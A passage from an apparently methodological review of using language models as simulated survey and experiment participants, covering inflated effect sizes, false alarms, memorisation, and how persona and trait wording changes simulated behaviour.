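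These success rates mean little without the false-alarm rate. Where the original studies had found no significant effect, Cui and colleagues' models found one 68% to 83% of the time. If a researcher simulates 200 experiments, of which 100 would show an effect in people and 100 would not, rates near the middle of Cui and colleagues' ranges would produce 77 significant effects in the first group and 75 in the second. Only 51% of the significant simulated results would then match an effect in people, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

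A researcher can exclude some false alarms by counting only results in the predicted direction. If false alarms are equally likely to point either way, about two-thirds of the results that remain will be right. That may be good enough for deciding what to test next, but not for publishing a finding about people.

Some of the false alarms may be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the simulated data were less noisy and gave narrower confidence intervals. Only larger human studies could show how often this happens.

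Published findings are an imperfect standard. When researchers retested 274 published claims with new human participants, only 55% replicated, and the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Cui and colleagues simulated different claims, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But if a model's results match published findings more often than new participants' results do, the model may be reproducing the literature, including its mistakes. This is one reason to give more weight to Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive. Its studies were preregistered, which makes it harder for researchers to report only the analyses that worked.

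*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that simulations often get the direction of an effect right, but that it is less certain whether the same statistical analysis would lead to the same conclusions on simulated data as on human data.

### How a narrow spread inflates effects

Cui and colleagues' simulated effects were two to three times as large as the published ones. Too little variation among simulated answers can inflate a standardized effect even if every average is correct, as it did with the food bank's two letters.

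For a more extreme case, suppose that, on a 100-point scale, people average 40 in one condition and 30 in the other, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The standardised effect is

d = (40 − 30) / 20 = 0.5.

A silicon sample has exactly the same averages, but its standard deviation is only 5. Now

d = (40 − 30) / 5 = 2.0.

With an effect of d = 0.5, a randomly chosen person from the higher group outscores one from the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 92% for d = 2.0. The simulated treatment appears to separate the two groups almost completely, when in people they overlap heavily.

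Simulated answers often have a narrow enough spread to inflate the effect size d noticeably. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, reported that GPT-3.5's answers to studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology, lacked variety. In most of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed, the narrow spread would multiply d by 1.6 to 2.0 even if the simulated averages were correct.

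Cui and colleagues measured effects with Fisher's z, a transformed correlation that is roughly half of d when effects are small, so the reduced variation within groups could account for the lower end of the inflation they found. The rest would probably require the differences between group averages to be too large as well. Li Ning told Tsinghua University that the models have both problems, giving "bigger between-group differences and smaller within-group differences."

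A researcher can tell the two apart by reporting the difference in the original units along with each standard deviation. If a human standard deviation is available, dividing the simulated difference by it removes the inflation caused by a narrow spread. In the example, this gives 10/20, or 0.5 again. This division does not correct a simulated difference between averages that is itself too large.

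### What thousands of answers are a sample of

A narrow spread of answers also makes the p-value smaller for a given difference. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work, and chance tends to produce smaller differences when answers vary less. Collecting more answers has the same effect, and a researcher can collect as many from a language model as the budget allows.

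Suppose the food bank's family letter raises simulated willingness to give by half a point out of 100. The standard deviation is 5 points, and the researcher calls the model 5,000 times for each letter. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/5,000) = 0.1 points, so the difference is five standard errors from zero and p is less than one in a million. In a human study with 100 people per letter and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the study could not reliably detect a half-point difference.

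The tiny p-value is correct, but it applies only to the model. If the researcher runs the same two prompts again, the averages will almost certainly differ in the same direction. Almost any change in wording shifts a model's probabilities a little, so with enough calls nearly every comparison becomes statistically significant. This may explain some of the false alarms in Cui and colleagues' results.

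More calls reduce sampling error but not the model's own error. If the model overstates the effect by 3 points, the typical total error is √(0.7² + 3²) = 3.1 points with 100 calls per condition and 3.0 points with 5,000.

If an outcome has a standard deviation of 20 points, a human experiment with about 90 people in each of two groups has a standard error of 3 points. A simulation with an error of 3 points is therefore about as informative as a study of 180 people, no matter how many simulated participants it has. A researcher can know that the error is 3 points only if someone has compared the model with people in similar experiments.

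Giving each of the 5,000 calls a different persona makes the sample look more like a population, but the same model still produces every answer. If that model responds more strongly than people do to sad stories about families, it will do so across thousands of personas. The relevant sample for judging whether to trust the model is the set of experiments in which researchers have checked it against people. Ashokkumar and colleagues used 70 such experiments, a respectable number but far smaller than the number of simulated answers.

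### Realistic answers can give the wrong effects

Human experiments are expensive, so researchers often check only whether simulated answers look realistic and hope that the treatment effects will be right too. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether the two go together by measuring both on the same simulated answers.

They used a climate experiment that had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to none. One intervention told participants that 99% of climate scientists agree about climate change, and another asked them to write a letter to themselves from the future. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which it measured with a task where participants could work to have up to eight trees planted.

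Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, played each participant. The persona gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household possessions, politics and estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. For people who had received an intervention, the prompt also included its text. Li and Ji compared the models with two standard statistical methods, ordinary linear regression and LASSO, a version of regression that drops weak predictors. The table gives average errors on a 100-point scale:

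| | Regressions | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 |
| Treatment effects, all outcomes | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Effects on belief | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Effects on policy support | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Effects on action | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |

The language models were almost as accurate as the regressions on individual answers, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large.

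The comparison is uneven because Li and Ji fitted the regressions to people's answers from this same experiment, while the language models were given none of those answers. They also describe the fitting inconsistently. According to the methods section, they trained a separate regression for each condition. If so, the regressions were fitted to outcomes from both treated and untreated people, and the training data more or less contained the effects they were supposed to predict.

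A supplementary table instead describes regressions fitted to the records of all 12 conditions together. If those regressions did not include which intervention each person received, they would predict the same answer for a treated and an untreated person with the same profile. Their predicted effects would be close to zero, so their errors would be about as large as the real effects. The language models would then have done worse than a forecast that no intervention works. Even simulations that rank treatments well can do this, as the example of the doubled effects showed.

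Some of the error also comes from the human data. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 people per condition in each country. If the standard deviation for belief is about 20 points, chance alone would shift a country's observed effect by about 2.5 points on average, and even perfect predictions would be off by that much. So the regressions' error of 3.0 points was close to the lowest possible.

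Li and Ji's better evidence for their main claim comes from comparisons among the simulations, which don't depend on the regressions. Across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries (Chile, China and Portugal) were among both the ten with the most accurate answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, when chance would produce one or two. Noise in the human data would weaken any such correlation, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. But a researcher who relied on the simulation only in countries where its answers looked accurate would have gained very little.

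Choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers were could make the estimated effects much less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts on people from the control group, as a researcher would have to do before running the real experiment. One prompt they selected gave the model the actual answers of six similar people. In the full test, this prompt produced the most accurate answers for all three models, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The increases are especially surprising because the six people were in the same experimental condition as the person being simulated, so their answers contained some information about the real effect.

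Another prompt had the model work out the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. This reduced the error in the effects in eight of the nine combinations and brought the overall error down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but it did not consistently improve the answers themselves. A researcher who chose the prompt with the most realistic answers would therefore not have chosen this one.

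Two further climate experiments partly repeated this pattern. In one, with 5,948 people in 12 countries, adding other people's answers did reduce the error in the effects, from 26.5 to 19.3 points. But the reasoning prompt reduced it to 4.3, even though it produced the least accurate answers of the three prompts tested. In the other, with 14,837 people in 27 countries, the reasoning prompt again produced the least accurate answers and the most accurate effects, but the differences were small. So more accurate answers can come with more accurate effects, but researchers can't assume that they will.

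*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) helps explain why a model can give realistic answers but still fail to predict an experiment's effects. A/B tests are experiments in which companies compare two versions of a product. To simulate one, a model has to capture both how users normally behave and how the change affects them. Training a model on users' ordinary behaviour makes its answers more realistic but gives it no particular reason to learn the effects of changes. This is an argument for training on experiments themselves, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

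The effects on action were particularly hard to predict. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with action, because many people who worry about the climate do little about it. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt, even though the model answered questions about the two in separate runs. A campaign that changes beliefs but not behaviour could easily look successful in such a simulation.

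Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions for GPT-4o-mini, including a version that reversed the argument. When the text said that scientists blame natural cycles for climate change, the model's overestimate of the effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, so the model was responding to the content. The errors for action showed no consistent pattern. Reversing the scientists' message changed the error by −1.3 points, while only removing its persuasive content changed it by +3.5.

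The exaggerated link between belief and action can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning prompt produced the strongest link but also the most accurate effects. When Li and Ji told the model to infer views and behaviour separately, the simulated effects on action became less accurate for all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour often changes less than opinion helped with one intervention, made almost no difference to another, and increased the error by 8 points for the third. An intervention's text may also cause errors by changing the kind of person the model portrays, but these tests did not isolate that effect.

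These results come from small models and a single subject. A larger model might do better, and the results don't contradict Ashokkumar and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's effects line up well with real ones in American surveys. But Li and Ji do show that realistic answers are no substitute for comparing simulated effects with real ones.

### Did the models already know the results?

A simulated experiment might also match a real one because the model was trained on reports of it, and that kind of match doesn't help a researcher who wants to know about a new experiment. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, point out that published experiments are probably in the models' training data, so the important test is whether a model can predict the results of entirely new designs.

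Some evidence does point to memory. Peng and colleagues' twins showed the default effect in its classic version but not in a new one. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly changed the meaning of their materials. They found notable differences between people's responses and the models', even for CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on responses from psychology studies. A model that relied on the familiar version of a text would behave this way, but so would one that gave too little weight to the changed words.

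For the best results, there is stronger evidence that the model wasn't relying on memory. If GPT-4 had been recalling published findings, its predictions should have been worse for unpublished studies, but in Hewitt and colleagues' working paper they were slightly better. Persson and colleagues tested for memorisation in their simulated A/B tests and got an average score of 0.093, at or below the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.3 range reported for text a model has not memorised. When Aher and colleagues reproduced classic findings in 2022, they wrote some of their own materials, including new misleading sentences and a new obedience scenario, so that the model couldn't just complete a text it had seen.

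New wording rules out recitation, but a model can still use general knowledge of what psychologists have found. A model trained on many accounts of Milgram's experiment could predict that most people in a new obedience scenario will obey. Many unpublished studies also test variations on familiar ideas, so a model can predict their results without having seen them. This is a legitimate way to forecast, and human experts do it too, but it is likely to fail when people don't behave as the literature suggests. Experiments where that happens are often the ones most worth running. The most informative test would therefore use experiments whose results surprised experts and came out after the model's training ended.

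## How does the wording that defines a trait change the size of its effect?

In the experiments so far, the treatment was usually something a participant read, such as a letter or a message about the climate. A researcher can also vary the participant, by comparing what an agreeable persona does with what a persona who isn't agreeable does. The treatment is then the trait definition, the words that describe the trait and how strongly the persona has it. The size of the effect depends heavily on which words the researcher picks. This complicates what looks like a real advantage of simulation, since researchers can't make a human volunteer more agreeable for an experiment.

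Take a dictator game in which one player decides how much of $100 to give to another. Agreeableness is the Big Five trait that covers trust, cooperation and concern for others. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, cite human studies in which more agreeable players gave more. A researcher who wants to reproduce that finding could define the trait in any of these ways:

- A bare label: "You are an agreeable person."
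- A list of adjectives: "You are trusting, cooperative, sympathetic, polite and altruistic."
- A sentence about conduct: "You are an agreeable person who shares money with strangers."

### When the definition contains the outcome

The sentence about sharing money will probably produce the largest gifts, but it describes the behaviour that the game measures, so those gifts can't be evidence about agreeable people. They would show only that the model follows instructions, as the equal splits did in Horton and colleagues' games.

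In a human study, the questionnaire score and the gift are separate observations. Agreeableness questionnaires often ask about helping others, so they also overlap a little with the outcome. But someone who claims to be generous can still keep the $100, and the study would record that. In the simulation, both the claim and the gift come from the sentence that defines the trait.

Lists of adjectives can have a milder version of this problem. For example, the agreeableness adjectives in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) include "altruistic", which is close to "gives money away". If the prompt gives only the label "agreeable", the model has to supply the meaning, presumably from what people have written about agreeable characters. The gift then reflects a common belief about agreeable people, which may not be true.

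Circular definitions are easy to write by accident, because a vivid persona needs some behaviour in it. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave language models 20 personas for a game in which two players repeatedly choose to share a prize or try to take it all. One persona "gives more than he receives", and another refuses to exploit anyone, even at personal cost. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the personas on the Big Five and grouped the trusting and altruistic ones as "Prosocial". This group turned out to be among the most consistently cooperative. That is close to finding that characters who refuse to exploit anyone don't exploit anyone. (Leon and colleagues present the work as a baseline for later studies with human players, not as evidence about people.)

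Models did not always follow even such direct wording. Two of the four models that played the personas, phi4 and Ministral 3, shared the prize in every round of most games, although one persona was selfish and another vengeful. So a circular definition doesn't guarantee a large effect, but an effect of any size measures how closely the model follows its instructions.

### How agreeable is "very agreeable"?

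A definition that avoids the outcome still has to specify a dose, meaning how much of the trait the persona has. Suppose that agreeableness and giving correlate at 0.2 in people. (This is an illustrative figure, but correlations between traits and behaviour are often modest.) If the relationship is a straight line, each additional standard deviation of agreeableness goes with 0.2 standard deviations more giving. People one standard deviation above the mean then differ from people one below it by

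0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations.

People two standard deviations above and below the mean on the trait differ by 0.8 standard deviations in their gifts. If the standard deviation of gifts is $20, that difference is $16, compared with $8 for people one standard deviation above and below the mean. Both figures correctly describe the same human relationship, so the correct size of a simulated effect can't be determined without specifying how far apart the personas are on the trait.

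Words like "very" and "extremely" don't specify how far a persona is from the average person on a trait. Suppose a "very agreeable" persona gives $50 and a "very disagreeable" one gives $10, a difference of two standard deviations in giving. If agreeableness and giving correlate at 0.2, the personas would have to be ten standard deviations apart in agreeableness to produce that difference, with each five from the mean. Only about one person in 3.5 million is that far above average. Either the personas describe people who hardly exist, or the model exaggerates the link between agreeableness and giving, and we can't tell which from the $40 difference alone.

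Reporting a correlation instead of a difference doesn't avoid the problem. A human correlation of 0.2 would rise to 0.38 if a researcher recruited only people exactly two standard deviations above or below the mean. It would rise to 0.63 if the answers within each group also varied only half as much as people's, as simulated answers often do. A simulation could therefore produce a correlation three times the human one even if it got every group's average gift right.

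#### Graded adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to vary the strength of a trait through wording. They combined 104 adjectives for the low and high ends of the Big Five traits, such as "uncooperative" and "cooperative", with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to produce nine levels of each trait. The models then answered a 300-item personality questionnaire.

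In 11 of the 12 models, the rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the questionnaire score averaged at least 0.80 across the traits. But rank correlation reflects only the order of the scores, and the same wording changed them by very different amounts in different models. From the lowest level to the highest, the typical score on a five-point scale rose by 3.67 points with Flan-PaLM 540B, out of a possible 4, but by only 0.78 with Mistral 7B Instruct.

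When Park and colleagues assigned every participant the average Big Five score, the error was 0.65 points, which implies a human standard deviation of about 0.8 if the scores follow a bell curve. On that scale, "extremely" high and "extremely" low are roughly 4.6 standard deviations apart in Flan-PaLM 540B, like the top 1% and bottom 1% of people, and about one standard deviation apart in Mistral 7B Instruct. If the trait has a correlation of 0.2 with giving, identical prompts would produce an expected difference in giving of 0.9 standard deviations in Flan-PaLM and 0.2 in Mistral.

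How much a prompt shifts a trait also depends on what else is in the persona. When the prompt set only agreeableness, going from the lowest to the highest level raised the agreeableness score of the small Flan-PaLM 8B from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt also set the other four traits, the score rose only from 2.88 to 3.52. A researcher who adds a few more traits to make a persona realistic may be reducing the shift in the trait under study by more than half.

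#### Blending two prompts

Yeh and colleagues tried to set the strength of a trait with a number instead of an adverb. They write one prompt for each end of the trait and combine the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token under the two prompts. The simpler of their two methods takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Suppose that under the generous prompt, the model gives $50 with probability 0.8 and $0 with probability 0.2, while under the selfish prompt the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Weighting the prompts equally gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The average gift is now moderate, but the model still gives either $50 or nothing each time. In Yeh and colleagues' questionnaire tests, answers under this method tended to jump between extremes.

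They therefore preferred a contrastive method, which exaggerates the difference between the two prompts:

P′ = softmax(P_A + λ(P_A − P_B))

Here P_A and P_B come from the high-trait and low-trait prompts, λ is the dial, and softmax rescales the results into probabilities that add up to one. At λ = 0 only the high-trait prompt contributes, and at λ = −1 only the low-trait prompt does, so the values between the two descriptions run from −1 to 0. For the dictator game, Yeh and colleagues used settings from −30 to +30 in steps of 10. One of those settings, λ = 0, reproduces the high-trait prompt, and the other six lie outside the range that the two prompts describe. The dial allows finer gradations than "very" and "extremely", but nobody knows what level of the trait in a person corresponds to a setting such as λ = 20.

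Gifts rose with the settings for honesty-humility (a trait from a six-factor alternative to the Big Five), with a correlation of 0.74, and agreeableness, at 0.49, but not emotionality, at −0.03. Yeh and colleagues write that both the order of the traits and the strength of the correlations match human studies, but they give no human correlations. Evenly spaced, extreme settings also couldn't show that the simulated correlations are the right size.

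The ranking may also be partly circular. The honesty-humility prompt included "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain" and mentioned a lack of interest in a lavish lifestyle, both of which bear directly on how to divide $100. By contrast, one example sentence that Yeh and colleagues give for their concrete style is about having a short temper. A prompt about greed could easily change the amount given more than a prompt about anger would, even if the model had learned nothing about how these traits relate to giving in people.

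#### Taking the dose from people

A better way to control the strength of a trait is to describe it with material whose position on a human scale is known. In another test, Yeh and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing answers to 12 questionnaire items and a description of the trait as low, middling or high, then had it answer 12 other items about the same trait. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the five traits. They generated the example answers at random, but a researcher could use a real person's answers and would then know how that person compares with everyone else who took the questionnaire.

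An interview transcript can also define a persona's traits. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, asked 357 people 32 questions designed to bring out personality, which took about 34 minutes, and gave the transcripts to seven models. The average correlation between the simulated questionnaire scores and the people's own ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across models. The researchers object that adjective prompts push each persona toward the high or low end of a single trait, whereas real people have some amount of every trait. Personas built from interviews keep this mix, but researchers cannot change one trait and leave the rest alone.

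### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

All these ways of checking the dose rely on a questionnaire, so they assume that a persona with the right score will also behave in line with it. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, this assumption held for writing. Four models wrote social media posts as each persona, and an automated tool rated the personality in the text. For agreeableness, the ratings had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 with the level set in the prompt.

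Across the five traits, the personas' questionnaire scores correlated with the ratings of their posts at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. Serapio-García and colleagues count this as a success because they aimed to show that the questionnaire measures something real about a model's output. For someone simulating people, though, 0.67 is an overestimate. Some of the excess probably arises because a sample with equal numbers of personas at nine trait levels contains far more extreme characters than a human population does.

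A model's choices can respond less to a persona than its prose does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave agreeable personas to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several smaller open models. They compared each model's answers on a personality questionnaire and a sycophancy test with its answers under a default prompt. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and they recorded whether it switched sides. They ran both tests with three ways of writing the persona, all taken from earlier research.

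Han and colleagues measured how well each outcome predicted which persona the model had been given. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by 37 to 81 (coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.4 (coefficients of −0.05 to 0.32). A second persona, for self-regulation, also changed the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking in a card game under any of the three wordings.

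Han and colleagues conclude that personas change how models describe themselves but have little or inconsistent effect on what they do. A small effect on behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. The largest coefficient for sycophancy was 0.32, and when an effect is small, a coefficient of this kind is roughly the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. If agreeableness and conformity correlated at 0.2 in people, we would expect the same difference in conformity between people of average agreeableness and people 1.6 standard deviations above average. The paper compares the direction of the effects with human research but not their size, so it can't show whether the effect on sycophancy is too weak or the enormous effect on the questionnaire is unrealistic.

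The agreeable persona had a clear effect on sycophancy with one wording (p < 0.001) and essentially none with another, although all three wordings moved the questionnaire scores by similar amounts. A researcher who used the questionnaire to check the strength of the persona would have judged the three definitions nearly equivalent, then reached different conclusions about agreeableness and conformity depending on which one they used. The questionnaire can also show that a definition affects a trait other than the intended one, as when the self-regulation persona raised conscientiousness scores even more reliably than self-regulation scores.

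The same definition can also have different effects in different tasks. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) used the same adjective prompts in small talk, a refund dispute, a group decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. Personas with high agreeableness used more than twice as many positive emotion words as those with low agreeableness, and the figures were almost identical in all four settings. But when another model rated the personality in each conversation, the differences between high and low personas were clearer in small talk and the group decision than in the other two settings. Han, Kwon and Gratch note that people also express their traits more in some situations than in others, so the personas would have to be compared with people to find out whether these changes are realistic.

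### One persona in three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, isolated the effect of the situation by changing the story around a task while keeping the task the same. They built three text games: a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer traces a fault in a company's computers, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

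The games have nearly the same structure. Each has four stages, six locations and seven scenarios, with five to seven characters and 12 to 15 documents. At every turn the player can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move, but can use each source of information only once per stage. Between stages the program clears the model's context and carries forward only its last answer, so that an early success or mistake can't compound over later stages.

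Wang and colleagues wrote ten personas based on learning styles, such as one who reads carefully and verifies facts, one who learns through conversation, and one who thinks about the big picture. Each persona had the same description in every game. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B) played each persona three times in each scenario of each game, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

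The story turned out to matter much more than the persona. It explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variance in how often the models read, talked and tested. (The one exception among the four actions was moving, where Llama's personas mattered slightly more than the story.) These are GPT-4o's averages:

| Share of actions | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
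| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The small differences in the number of characters can't account for a fivefold difference in talking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn from their training text to associate medicine with consultation and computing with documentation. They tested this by predicting that a new game set in a restaurant kitchen would produce more talking than the average of the first three. It did, with talking making up 21% of actions compared with 18%.

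The ratio of 5 to 31 doesn't carry over to other personas or stories, because it depends on how strong the personas and stories are. Ten mild learning styles will explain less variance than ten extreme characters would. Wang and colleagues also didn't have people play the games. Human players might well read more when fixing a computer than when questioning suspects, so the story's influence isn't in itself a sign that the simulation is wrong. It does show that a persona's effect in one setting may not appear in another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour in one game identified them correctly only 10.4% of the time in another, when guessing would achieve 10%.

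#### Removing the action words

Some personas kept a recognisable style across the games. Wang and colleagues measured this by calculating how far each persona deviated from the average persona in each game on 16 features of behaviour. They then correlated each persona's deviations between every pair of games and averaged the correlations. The resulting score is 1 for a persona that deviates in the same way in every game and about 0 for one whose deviations in one game are unrelated to those in another.

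They attribute consistency to behavioural anchors, which they define in two ways. In their experiment on wording, an anchor is a phrase that names an action available in the task, such as "conversation" when one of the options is to talk. Elsewhere in the paper, it is a feature on which the persona deviates in the same direction in every game. The number of such features explained 65% of the variation in consistency, but that is nearly true by definition, since a persona that deviates in the same direction in every game is consistent.

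The experiment is better evidence because it changes only the persona's wording. The original persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The rewritten one "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". GPT-4o played each version in 63 sessions:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra talking, in standard deviations** | | |
| Disease outbreak | 0.31 | 0.12 |
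| Computer fault | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Diamond theft | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| **Consistency between games** | | |
| Outbreak and fault | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Outbreak and theft | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Fault and theft | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The paper's main result is that average consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01, a drop of 95%. That percentage makes the result sound stronger than it is, because most of the drop comes from one pair of games. The original persona's score of 0.22 also wasn't reliably above chance. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, the top 5% of shuffles scored above 0.33. The drop is probably real, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.38.

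The effect on talking is clearer and more useful to anyone designing a persona. Across the three games, the original persona talked 0.64 standard deviations more than average, and the rewritten one 0.20 more. The two descriptions are supposed to mean the same thing, but the original had about three times as large an effect on talking, the most relevant behaviour.

It is less certain that the missing action words caused all of this, because the rewritten persona is also much harder to understand. Many human actors would be unsure what to do with "Gravitates toward intersubjective knowledge construction". Testing a plain sentence without an action word, such as "You value other people's views", would separate the effect of removing action words from the effect of unclear wording.

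A second rewrite, of a persona who examines every available source once, reduced consistency from 0.86 to 0.37. But another table in the paper lists this persona's consistency with GPT-4o as about zero. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so this replication adds less support than it appears to.

### Could anchors explain both results?

Anchors might explain why personas affected questionnaire answers more than behaviour in *The Personality Illusion*. A personality questionnaire consists of statements such as "I value cooperation over competition", and an agreeable persona's adjectives nearly repeat them, so the persona is full of anchors for the questionnaire. In the sycophancy test, the model chooses whether to change its mind about a moral dilemma, and words such as "kind" or "cooperative" don't name either option. If anchors matter, the persona should have a large effect on the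 questionnaire and a small, unstable effect on the dilemmas, which is what the paper found.

This is an inference that neither paper tested, and some of the evidence points the other way. When Wang and colleagues counted the action words in each persona, the count did not significantly predict how recognisable the persona was in other games, though a test with only ten personas could easily miss a real relationship. The description of a persona who skims and trusts first impressions contained none of the listed action words, yet that persona was one of the most consistent. The persona who examines every source ranked ninth even though its description contained four, but those words pointed to every action at once and so didn't favour any.

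Naming an action in the prompt doesn't always change behavior, either. Wang and colleagues replaced the personas with instructions to devote at least 60% of actions to reading, talking or testing. The instructions increased the required action in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game, by as much as five standard deviations. The exception was the instruction to run tests in the diamond theft game, which had no effect. Similarly, Leon and colleagues' most cooperative models kept sharing the prize when given a selfish persona. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreeableness changed gifts in the dictator game, although their example of the wording is about temper. Anchors and the model's default behavior in each task probably both explain part of the difference between these last two results.

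A direct test would give the same models the bare label, the adjectives or the sentence about sharing money, and run each version through a questionnaire, a dictator game and a sycophancy test. If anchors explain the pattern, the sentence about sharing money should have a large effect on gifts and little effect on sycophancy, while the adjectives should mainly affect the questionnaire answers.

Wang and colleagues advise people who build AI agents to write personas in terms of concrete actions, because such personas are more likely to behave the same way in a new task. In research about people, that advice creates circularity. Wording that makes a trait's effect large and dependable often makes it uninformative, because the persona already describes the behavior being measured. A persona who "shares money with strangers" in a dictator game is a clear case, and a persona who "prefers conversation"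 in a game with an option to talk differs only in degree.

### Demographic labels and invented detail

The wording of a demographic persona also changes how strongly it affects the output, even though "Hispanic" and "female" don't describe any behaviour. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of signalling race and gender in five open-weight models. It conveyed them by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a description ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"). It combined each of these with a direct instruction ("You are..."), a third-person one ("Think of...") or a short interview in which the persona had already stated its race and gender.

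When the models wrote self-descriptions, surnames and interviews produced less stereotyped text. In all five models, both reduced the number of words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for Asian ones. The most extreme difference was in which language the models wrote. With the prompt "Think of a Hispanic woman" and its equivalents, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. With surnames in the same third-person format, it wrote all of them in English.

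The wording mattered less for survey answers. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers to 100 Pew questions. Random answers scored 0.25. OLMo-2-7B, the best model, scored about 0.14 with most prompts and 0.12 when the interview format stated race and gender explicitly. Surnames didn't improve the score. So the wording that best avoids stereotypes in free text doesn't necessarily predict opinions best. Surnames also bring in information the researcher didn't intend. For example, models treated some surnames common among Black Americans as belonging to people living in France.

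Even with better wording, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were further from the real answers than random guessing was. Llama usually identified a group's most common answer, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%.

Some researchers try to make basic demographic personas more lifelike by having a model invent more details. These details act as trait definitions that the researchers didn't choose. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with about a million personas and six open-weight models. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. At the second level, a model added facts such as income and occupation. At the third, it added subjective details such as political views and hobbies, and at the fourth, it wrote a free-form life story.

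The more the model wrote, the further left the simulated votes moved from the real ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the personas with life stories voted for the Democratic candidate in every state in 2024. The results for 2016 and 2020 also drifted left, even though the model's training data probably covered those elections. The detailed personas were also more likely to prefer an environmentally friendly car costing $10,000 more, and to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

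The reason may lie in the life stories, which Li and colleagues found became more positive and more subjective as the model added detail. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely absent. In effect, the model gave everyone a warmer personality. Li and colleagues didn't run a dictator game, but personas like these would probably give more than the census personas. A researcher who used the life-story personas would have raised agreeableness across the whole sample without ever mentioning it.

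Detail can help when it comes from interviews with real people, as in Park and colleagues' study, because an interview adds facts about the person. A story that a model invents from an age, sex, race and state adds only the model's assumptions about people of that description. Personas that a model builds from a trait score also reflect its assumptions. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) found in *The Personality Trap* that raising one score can also change the persona's politics and gender.

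## Does changing one thing in the prompt change only that thing?

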